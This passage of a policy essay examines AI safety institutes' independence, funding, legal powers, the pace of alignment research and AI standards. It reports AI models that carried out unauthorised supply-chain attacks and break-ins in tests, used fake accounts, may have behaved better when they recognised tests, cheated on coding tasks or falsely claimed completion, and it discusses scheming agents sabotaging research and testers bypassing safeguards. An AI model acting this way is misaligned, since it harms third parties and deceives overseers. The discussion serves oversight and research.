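These agreements are an improvement. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of its evidence on misalignment, but the new terms would not allow that. Working inside a company also lets evaluators study things that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as how well the company monitors its own agents.

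However, the company still chooses the evaluators and how many there are. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have weaker rights to publish. Redactions can also matter a great deal, as they did in METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic. The comparison with bank examiners is incomplete, because their authority comes mainly from the fact that a bank cannot legally turn them away.

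Private evaluators can complement AISI. They may spot problems sooner because they see more of a company's daily work, while AISI can use classified information and advise ministers directly. But if a developer can decide what each of them sees, nobody outside the company is guaranteed to have all the relevant information.

### Independence from ministers

A safety body can lose its independence to its own government as easily as to a company. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has been acting director since then. Congress began asking in August why the centre no longer published reports on how safely models performed.

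The same story, carried by ABC News, described the centre's informal reporting line to the White House. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more money. Even OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more support.

The claim about the White House reporting line depends on two anonymous former officials, so it is less certain than the vacancy or the missing reports. The reports had stopped before August, while the reporting line was described in November as recent. The reporting line therefore probably did not cause the reports to stop, though it could make it harder to resume them.

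The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks from his scientific advisers, but it did not explain why the centre stopped publishing.

A legislature could fix much of this without giving a safety body any power over companies, which could still refuse its tests. The House science committee's bill would establish the centre in law, making it harder for the government to reorganise. A statute could also give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its results after a set delay.

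The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the same weakness, because it is part of a ministry and no act of Parliament protects it. So far it has been more open. On 28 September, while the White House's request was still in force, it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. AISI also published a report on its own failure in the hacking test that affected real people. Both publications are good signs, but a future minister could discourage such reports without breaking any law.

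### Whether company money is a conflict of interest

Anthropic and Amazon Web Services support AISI's Alignment Project, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. AISI also tests Anthropic's models, so it is evaluating one of its research partners.

Sponsor influence is not a serious problem for most of the project's grants. A mathematician who proves a theorem about debate has little reason to flatter Anthropic, and other mathematicians can check the proof. The risk is greater when AISI decides what to fund. For example, a project on legal liability for AI accidents might be useful to the public but unwelcome to a sponsor. AISI could reduce the risk by publishing who chose the grants and keeping sponsors out of the decisions.

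Company money would be much more worrying if it paid for the teams that evaluate models, though even then its source would matter less than whether the company could stop paying. Sponsors of the Alignment Project can leave, but the banks and insurers that fund Britain's Financial Conduct Authority pay compulsory fees, which they cannot withhold if they dislike an investigation.

A developer's strongest leverage over AISI is probably early access to its next model. AISI could replace a few million pounds of computing credits with public funds, but it cannot buy that access elsewhere. An institute that expects to need a company's cooperation in three months has some reason to soften its current findings. There is no public evidence that AISI has done so, and its report on Astra suggests that it is willing to embarrass a developer, but outsiders see only what it publishes.

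### Whether developers act on the findings

Two cases from 2025 show that government testing can lead a developer to improve a product. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* that CAISI had found two new security weaknesses in its computer-using product, ChatGPT Agent. The company fixed them within one business day. AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

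Anthropic gave a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Government testers had found a way past its safeguards that pointed to a wider design problem, so the company restructured the safeguards instead of patching a single fault. Restructuring is more valuable because attackers can often get around a patch with a small change.

In both cases the developer had good reasons to act, because the fixes protected its reputation and did not require it to withdraw a product. It is much less clear how a developer would respond if AISI found a fault that would take six months to correct while a competitor was about to release a rival model. No published case shows a developer giving up a major release on AISI's advice.

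Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Judging the programme also requires knowing how many the developers fixed, how long they took, and whether the fixes worked. Companies naturally publicise their successes, and AISI has reason to keep unfixed weaknesses secret. It could still publish yearly totals for each developer without revealing how any attack works. Software security researchers commonly go further and publish the flaw itself after giving the company a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix it.

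Some evidence suggests that many weaknesses remain. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times story published in The Star in May 2026, reported that AISI's testers had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The testers attack models for a living, so an ordinary criminal might take far longer or give up, but one person who succeeds can tell everyone else how.

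Even when a newer model does better on a test, the reason may be unclear. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model in the test that got out of control. But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the second explanation is right, developers may have improved the test result without fixing the problem.

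The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the social effects of AI, had criticised voluntary testing on similar grounds in *Safety first?* (2024). It argued that companies could limit what AISI examined, and that AISI had no power to act if it found a model unsafe. AISI's access has since improved greatly but its powers have stayed the same, which supports the second point more than the first.

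AISI's influence on government is easier to document. In September Narayan (2026) told Parliament, in *Artificial intelligence update*, that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024, according to AISI's tests. Narayan used this finding to explain why the government needed to respond to that summer's incidents. On 30 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies that were using AI to improve AI. Burnham read MPs part of a letter he had received from AISI the day before and set out four principles for AI safety. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

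### Proposals for legal powers

British governments have been promising legislation for some time. In its reply to the MPs who had found the gaps in access, the government said it would regulate the companies developing the most powerful models and put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But the stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so the government was not promising AISI a right to demand access to models.

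Ministers then became vaguer. In July 2025 an MP asked the technology minister, Feryal Clark, about statutory powers for the institute. Ten days earlier she had promised an AI bill in reply to a question about compulsory testing, but Clark (2025) now replied in a written answer, *AI Security Institute*, that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the Lords much the same answer that October when a member asked about binding regulatory functions.

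This answer does not really address frontier models. A financial regulator can decide how banks may use a chatbot, but it has no reason to check before release whether the model can help with biological weapons.

By summer 2026 ministers were keeping the option of a law open. On 8 July Narayan told MPs that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Later that summer, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, he said he would consider regulation if it became the best way to secure testing. IT Pro's *Reports* quotes him as not wanting to be "obsessing only with the mechanism". On 23 September, three weeks after AISI failed to receive Mythos 5.1, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the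 full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he planned amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would make operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, report AI-related breaches. The amendments would not bind the developers who decide whether AISI sees a model.

Calls for a law have come from both Houses of Parliament. In a Lords debate in June, a peer proposed a committee of both Houses to examine a draft AI bill before ministers introduced it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave a more detailed list of gaps, which includes access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on models that companies use internally, and protection for whistleblowers. The last two would help with risks that testing before release can miss, because a company may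 use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it, and an employee may be the only person willing to tell anyone outside.

American legislators have also focused on incidents. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) links his proposal to an OpenAI test in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI's own accident suggests that any such rule should also cover government testers.

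### Would enforcement powers make companies less candid?

The best argument against giving AISI legal powers is that it would learn less from companies. Engineers may talk freely to a research institute that can help them fix a problem. If the institute could fine their employer, lawyers would join the meetings and the company would hand over only what the law required. AISI might then have the right to test every model but no longer receive the informal warnings it uses to decide what to test for.

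This worry is reasonable, especially while nobody can write a complete list of what an inspector should ask for. But it is mainly a reason to keep research separate from punishment, which a government can do. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can enter a crash site and require witnesses to give evidence, but its purpose is to prevent accidents, and it leaves blame and punishment to others. AISI could similarly have a right of access while a separate regulator handled fines and orders to withdraw a model.

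Even if AISI were separate from the regulator, it would have to tell the regulator about any dangerous fault it found, and companies would know that. Parliament would need to decide which findings AISI must pass on, perhaps only those that suggest a risk of serious harm. It could also protect companies that promptly report their own mistakes. Companies would still be somewhat less candid, but under voluntary arrangements AISI already misses information when a developer, or its government, decides not to share a model.

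A legal right of access would also have had a limited effect in September. Britain can make early testing a condition of selling a model there, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it could have obeyed such a law without giving AISI access. For models on general sale, the law would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a reason either to resist the White House's request or to delay releasing them in Britain. AISI therefore needs good relations with Washington whether or not Parliament gives it powers.

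### Relying less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to take on work that depends less on seeing models before release. They propose that it help build a British market in AI assurance, in which specialist firms test systems for the companies and public bodies that use them. AISI already publishes Inspect, free evaluation software that several other national institutes use. If Inspect became the industry standard, new testing firms would have lower costs and buyers could compare different firms' results more easily.

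AISI would also help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation body could certify the firms that met them. AISI would need a wider mandate for this, though not necessarily any power over developers.

Their other suggestions include research with ARIA on how to verify claims about AI systems and trace the actions of AI agents. Countries that distrust each other could use good verification methods to check compliance with an agreement, and Britain may be well placed to develop these methods because it is not one of the two leading AI powers. They also warn AISI against becoming a research funder, but AISI funds research through the Alignment Project. Those grants let it use experts it could never hire, so the warning is a better argument for limiting the staff time spent on the programme than for closing it.

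An assurance market creates a conflict of interest when a developer pays the firm that tests its model, because the firm will want to be hired again. Certifying these firms would help only if the accreditation body checked their work and removed those that were too lenient. The firms would also need access to the models. A government that buys AI can help them get it without a new law, by refusing to buy any system whose developer has not let a certified firm test it.

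## Can public research funding keep pace?

The UK government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, promising to help AI safety "keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities". When OpenAI joined the project in February 2026, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at the company, also said that alignment "has to keep pace".

Keeping pace could mean that public spending on safety grows as fast as company spending on AI. It could also mean that public funders choose and finish projects as fast as companies improve their models. Or it could mean that researchers have a working safety method, and developers have adopted it, before anyone builds a model that needs it.

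Concern that public institutions move too slowly for new technology predates today's AI. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, helped to popularise the term "pacing problem" in a 2011 book on emerging technologies. He argued that technology was changing faster while laws stayed the same and institutions that revise them, such as legislatures and courts, were slowing down. He was writing about law and ethics, but public grant-makers may face a similar problem because they work to fixed deadlines and annual budgets.

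Readiness matters most, because money and speed are useful only if they help produce a method in time. A government could match a company's budget but fund the wrong research, or make quick grants to projects that still finish too late. A mathematician with a small grant could solve an important problem years before anyone needs the answer. Readiness is also the hardest of the three to check, because the deadline has no fixed date. It comes when AI reaches a certain level of capability, which happens sooner if companies speed up.

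### How much money there is

The Alignment Project began with £15 million. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that in February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in India, the government announced that £27 million was available for some 60 projects. That is roughly £450,000 per project, although grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. British taxpayers provided only part of the money. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute in addition to the original backers.

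In October 2026 the government promised AISI an extra £120 million. This was part of a package of about £600 million, aimed largely at health and security threats from AI, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). AISI tests models as well as doing research, so only some of the money is likely to go towards technical solutions.

The American centre has much less. Congress gave it, then called CAISI, up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the bill that the House science committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, and the committee's chairman promised to work on the figure as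 the bill progressed. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

The biggest recent grant for alignment theory came from a philanthropic funder and went to a group that included several people who had just worked for the British government. In June 2026 researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, an alignment theory start-up, launched a nonprofit called Sequent, as Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461*. The nonprofit is now called Resolution, and its chief scientist is Geoffrey Irving, who previously held that post at AISI. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs.

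| Funding | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million, or about $36 million | More than 60 outside projects |
| Extra money for AISI, October 2026 | £120 million, or about $161 million | Testing and research at AISI |
| US centre (CAISI), fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million | One year of testing and standards work |
| US centre, proposed for 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | The same, with wider duties |
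| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | Staff, computing power and a few grants to others |
| Anthropic's operating expenses, 2025 | Over $12 billion | The whole company, for one year |

These totals measure different things. Anthropic spent about $33 million a day, so the whole first round of the Alignment Project would have paid for little more than one day of the company's operations. But those operations include serving customers, which a theorist does not need to pay for. It would be fairer to compare public funding with what companies spend on alignment research, but they do not usually publish that figure. Public funders cannot match the companies' total budgets, but they may not need to, since even Resolution, which intends to buy a lot of computing power, does not plan any large training runs.

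The grant to Resolution also complicates the argument that safety research needs public money because companies underinvest in it, since charities can fund public goods too. The charity that made the grant gave Resolution more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded in total. Resolution expects more philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation, and more after Anthropic's stock market flotation, but the value of those donations would depend heavily on AI companies' share prices. Public funds are a useful second source, particularly for work that might lower those prices.

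### The grant cycle and METR's time horizons

The Alignment Project's timetable was quick for a public research fund. According to the UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, applicants had six weeks from the launch on 30 July 2025 to submit a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to work on a full application with an assigned research sponsor. AISI planned to tell them the result between 5 and 19 November, at most 3.7 months after launch. The government announced the awards around 20 February 2026, 6.7 months after launch.

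METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how far models can advance in that time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If that rate holds, growth over any period is

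2^(months ÷ 3.6)

At this rate, the length of tasks the best models can handle grows about 3.6-fold in 6.7 months and about 37-fold in 18.7 months, the time from launch to the end of a 12-month project. A researcher who designed an experiment around the best model of July 2025 could therefore publish the results when the best models were handling tasks about 37 times as long.

The result is sensitive to the doubling time. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 130.8 days, or about 4.3 months, which gives roughly 3-fold growth by the awards and 20-fold by the end of the project. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Even a 10% change from 3.6 months would put growth by the end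 of the project between about 26-fold and 55-fold.

The 12 months is also an assumption, because the grant notice sets no standard length and some teams may have started before the public announcement. If they started on 19 November, as planned, and worked for a year, growth would be about 20-fold.

### Why longer time horizons do not measure risk

The time horizon estimates are less certain than the trend. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that the estimates rested on only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and could often be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks.

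The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more basic objection, that success on such tests is weak evidence of how models perform in real work. He compared estimates of METR-style horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, both for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models at the start of September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes in real work. OpenAI's horizon had also grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolations predicted.

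Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that a 37-fold increase means AI can do 37 times as much inside a company. It is weaker evidence that the real horizon is 12 minutes. He estimated the METR-style figure from a separate index of benchmark scores, and he acknowledges objections that this index may be unsuitable, that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

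Short time horizons are not very reassuring in any case. An interviewer from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, raised with Irving an argument by Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that companies will mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or a month, so the models will not learn strategies that take years. Irving replied that a model could write a plan in a week and then carry it out in steps that each take less than a week. A harmful project can therefore last much longer than the model's time horizon.

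The trend could also speed up. In a report on Anthropic in November, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast) as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

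None of these numbers shows when a safety method will fail. A filter that blocks requests for weapons might work equally well on models with two-hour and 70-hour horizons, while monitoring that depends on people reading an agent's work might become impractical somewhere in between. A funder would have to judge each method's limits separately.

### Research that outlasts a model

A long grant cycle does much less damage if the findings apply to later models, but findings from experiments on a particular model often don't. Irving gave the example of Sparrow, a chatbot that his team at DeepMind built in about 2022. They trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and it did this fairly well. When they later trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems. Irving fears that good behaviour could also fail to carry over when models move from human-level work to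 superhuman work.

Irving's interviewer pointed out that later models may generalise better. Irving accepted that this was possible but did not think anyone should rely on it. Nobody can yet collect data on superhuman systems, so researchers have to find a substitute. AI companies mostly use the strongest model they have. Researchers elsewhere can design small experiments that reproduce a problem they expect later, or describe the future system mathematically and work out what would happen. An academic with a modest grant can do either without access to a frontier model.

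Research on debate provides some evidence that such findings last. Several years ago, when Irving worked at OpenAI, he hired Beth Barnes, who now leads METR. She had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the solution. She found and fixed several flaws in the rules, but there was one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater could say that something seemed wrong but could not show where.

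Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and Irving says there is still no good solution. The result came from experiments with people, so it still held when better models arrived. Experiments with current models might even have missed the problem, because their debates tend to break down after a couple of exchanges. But so far this research has established only that an obstacle exists. Irving says no one can currently prove, even in a simplified setting, that any of the proposed methods for supervising a superhuman model would work.

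Resolution hopes for two kinds of lasting result. The first is a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn, which could show developers when to intervene in training. The second is an asymptotic guarantee, meaning a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as training time and data increase. Resolution does not expect to prove this for neural networks, so it plans to assume that training has certain properties, prove what follows, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

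*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can guarantee alignment across all the conditions in which people will use a model. Even a proof that a model always follows its developer's rule against attacking software would not ensure that it never helps an attacker. Suppose a user asks the model to build a secure chat application, and it finds a previously unknown flaw in a popular cryptographic library and works around it. The unusual workaround may show a hacker where the flaw is.

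The same paper argues that very rare failures still matter when people use a model often enough. A model that fails dangerously once in a million tasks will fail about a thousand times in a billion tasks. This is a strong argument against relying on a theorem alone, but a weaker one against funding work to prove it, because a result that rules out some failures leaves fewer for monitoring and other safeguards to catch.

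### Faster grants and more computing power

Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. A government would find that speed hard to match because it has to treat applicants fairly and account for the money. Coefficient Giving was also choosing one team with a well-known leader, whereas AISI ran an open competition that led to more than 60 awards. Arrow's advice to back many approaches early favours the open competition.

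Faster decisions would leave most of the delay in place. If selection takes 6.7 months, research 12 and adoption by developers another six, the total is nearly 25 months, so a call for proposals that opened this month would change what companies do in about January 2029. Making the awards in six weeks would save just over five months, or about a fifth of the total. That would still be valuable, because on METR's trend it would cut the growth by the end of the research from 37-fold to about 13-fold.

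A public funder could save more time by accepting applications all year, making small initial grants within weeks, and extending successful projects without another competition. It could also involve a developer from the beginning, so that the developer can start adopting the results before the final paper is finished.

AISI has not kept up a regular funding cycle. It says on its website, without giving a reason, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Three of Resolution's seven founders came from AISI, whose alignment team ran the Alignment Project. Their departure probably made a second round harder to run, but it may not be why AISI decided against one. The new £120 million could pay for another round if ministers and AISI want one.

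It is too early to judge the first round by its results, since even a team that started in November 2025 has had only about a year. The fund's website lists the number and size of the grants but no findings yet. AISI could make the programme easier to assess by publishing every project's aims, including those of projects that fail, because a well-documented failure can save another team a year of work.

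Many academics also cannot afford the computing power for large experiments. Amazon's £5 million in cloud credits would come to about £83,000 per project if divided evenly among 60 projects, which is enough for many small experiments but not for work on models of frontier size. In the United States, the House science committee voted 29–0 for a bill to give a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, a shared computing service for researchers that began as a pilot in 2024. Obernolte, who also sponsored that bill, feared that without it only large companies could do advanced research, and that they would do it behind closed doors.

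His plans also show how research money can become part of a bargain over regulation. He and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were drafting a broader bill to put both the American centre and the computing service into law. The draft included some safety provisions for frontier models but would also override many state AI laws. Whether that would be a good exchange depends on how strong the federal provisions are, because computing credits cannot replace a duty to report incidents.

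Computing power alone does not give researchers access to the strongest models. Resolution predicts that developers will increasingly require good security before sharing these models with outsiders, and that governments may sometimes have a say in the decision. Few university departments could meet those conditions alone. A public body could run one secure facility for many research groups, which may be a better use of its money than giving each group more computing credits.

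### The shortage of researchers

Extra money cannot immediately create experienced alignment researchers. Resolution says that a shortage of people qualified to help found new teams already limits how quickly funders can spend. In the short term, a larger public budget may therefore raise salaries or move people between organisations without producing much more research.

AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But it has lost Irving and at least two others from its alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, who worked on the debate safety case. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It pays well above academic and nonprofit salaries but cannot match the shares that AI companies offer. Its main office will be in Berkeley, California, with some researchers working remotely from London and elsewhere.

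For British taxpayers, this is a mixed result. AISI helped build a team that attracted $160 million, and Britain should still benefit because Resolution intends to publish most of its work openly. But AISI now has fewer senior people to choose grants and advise ministers. This lends some support to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's warning that AISI should not become a research funder, as managing a large fund takes up the same few experts' time.

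In the United States, the House bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" that the government's AI centre could hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew that one too. A limit on expert staff makes little sense for a small organisation that has to evaluate several new models a year, whatever its budget.

Training new researchers may be the best use of public money for AI safety research. Resolution does not currently plan to recruit people who need much mentoring, and worries that it may reduce opportunities for them by drawing senior researchers away from other organisations. Universities already train scientists, and governments already pay for doctoral and postdoctoral places. But a doctorate takes at least three years, so someone who starts now may finish after the most important decisions about superhuman systems have been made. Fellowships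 of a year or two for established mathematicians and computer scientists would produce results sooner.

### Automated safety research

If AI can do alignment research, a funder could make up for the shortage by buying computing time. Resolution is counting on this. It thinks AI agents became good enough at coding in late 2025 to run experiments, and it cites the AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as a sign that they can also do serious mathematics. If automation worked well, Resolution would try to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million.

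AISI published the main case for doubt only a month before Resolution's launch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents help people judge whether the next, more capable agent is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. If the evidence suggests it isn't, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor. Over time, the agents do more of the work, until the human researchers are like a funding body that reads finished reports.

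The first agent might be scheming and sabotage the research, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even with honest agents. They call a research task "crisp" if experts can agree on whether the answer is right, as with a mathematical proof. Other tasks are "fuzzy", such as deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a much stronger one. Alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is unreliable. An agent trained on people's approval will learn to produce answers that look right to them, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss.

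Papers that support the same conclusion are weaker evidence when they share an assumption. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each with a 30% chance of being wrong, and any one correct paper would be enough to show that the agent's successor is safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten papers are wrong is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 30% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is 30%. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and people may not notice which ones.

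In most sciences, researchers eventually discover such mistakes because a later experiment fails. With a much stronger AI system, they might discover the mistake only after deploying the system.

Some early signs support the concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, and people could easily detect many of these errors. Bowkis and colleagues worry about harder tasks, where errors would be more difficult to detect, but they argue this without measurements of such tasks.

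Evidence on automated researchers' abilities fits the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks quite well. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI systems on ten known failures, with 28 experienced human researchers for comparison. The systems could reduce such failures, but the study covered only problems that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

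METR's November update included tasks that require more judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good evaluations is a routine part of safety research, so the models' failure to do so is a serious limitation for now, though they may improve as they have at other tasks.

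Automating research could widen the gap between safety and capabilities. Companies can usually measure whether a model has become more capable, which makes capabilities research easier to automate. Safety researchers have to interpret indirect evidence. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes alignment research only 50% faster, alignment will fall further behind.

Irving and Pfau, who co-wrote the AISI paper, are founders of Resolution, so they evidently think automation is worth trying despite its problems. Resolution proposes using theory and experiments to check each other. An agent's idea would need both a proof in a simplified setting and a successful test on a real model, while experienced people would choose the questions. This should catch some errors that either check would miss alone, but Resolution says it is "not confident that automation will work in time".

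A government should know which kinds of error reviewers miss before it accepts a safety case written largely by AI. Public funders can help to find out by supporting two proposed experiments, both of which could start with existing models. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes from a completed research project, published after the agents' training data ends, and checking whether they reach the correct conclusions. In the other experiment, one team would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team, also with AI help, would look for them.

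## Can standards keep pace?

Standards usually come later than the research they draw on, because a committee needs something to agree on before it can write one. How much this delay matters depends on the kind of standard. A standard for how a company manages risk can stay useful for years, since it contains little about any particular model. A standard that sets a required level of safety for the model itself needs a reliable way to measure safety, and nobody has one for the most serious risks.

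### How a standard is made

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says developing a standard usually takes about three years. Its members are national bodies such as the British Standards Institution. One of them proposes a topic, and the others vote on whether it is worth pursuing. A working group of experts writes a draft, the wider committee comments, and the experts revise it. The national bodies then consult people in their own countries and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's active members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

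Under ISO's rules, a draft has consensus if no important group keeps opposing it on a substantial point, even if not everyone agrees. One determined group can still delay a draft for months.

When a standard is meant to support a law, the European Union adds one step before it is drafted and another after it is published. The European Commission first sends a request to recognised standards organisations. For the AI Act, these are the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. After they publish the standard, Commission officials check that it accurately reflects the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If it does, they list it in the EU's Official Journal.

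In the United States, NIST has a shorter process. Its own staff write a draft, take public comments and decide on the final text without a vote.

### How a voluntary document gains force

A company that follows a standard listed in the Official Journal gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it complies with the matching part of the law. It may prove its compliance in another way, but then it bears the cost and risk of doing so. In 2016, in a dispute over building stone in Ireland, the EU's Court of Justice held that listed standards form part of EU law. Draft standards have no such effect, as the European Commission stressed in a reply to the EU's ombudsman in February 2026.

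American states have also given legal weight to voluntary documents. A Texas law protects a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. When a standards body improves its document, these laws can become more demanding without a new vote.

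Buyers can write a standard into a contract, courts can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and insurers can charge more to customers who ignore it. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, began in 1894 with money from insurers worried about electrical fires. Insurers know much less about frontier AI because they have no record of past catastrophes to base premiums on.

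### Managing risk and measuring safety

ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard. It covers how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks, and how they record and correct problems. A performance standard instead sets a required result and a test for it. For example, the European standard for bicycle helmets includes a test that any competent laboratory can repeat. The laboratory drops a helmet with a dummy head inside so that it hits a flat anvil at about 5.4 metres per second, and the head's acceleration must stay below 250 times that of gravity.

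Certification to a process standard is much better evidence that a company has a procedure for checking its safeguards than that the safeguards are switched on. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and the following year it disclosed the eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

A performance standard would address this directly, but rare failures are expensive to measure. If a model fails with probability p on each task, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below some limit, a laboratory needs about

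3 ÷ limit

tests without a single failure. For a limit of one in a million, that is three million tests. At a dollar each they would cost $3 million, and the developer would have to repeat them after any update that might change the model's behaviour. The result would also hold only if the tests resembled real use and the model did not behave differently when it recognised a test. Attackers make the estimate less reliable still, because they look for the requests most likely to cause a failure.

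Publishing a test can also make it less reliable, because developers can train their models on the questions, even by accident. But if the questions stay secret, outsiders cannot check whether they are any good. A government safety body could hold the questions and run the test itself, which seems a better use of its position than writing another guide to risk management.

The Commission would like AI standards to be more like those for helmets. Its checklist for reviewers calls for reproducible tests and for requirements about a product's properties, not a company's competence or resources. Yet the first standard to support the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Act requires a quality management system, so this was a legitimate choice, but quality management was also one of the parts that needed the least new measurement.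 The standard on testing for bias opened for public comment only in October, according to Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026). Its drafters have to decide what counts as fair as well as how to test for it.

### How long the main documents took

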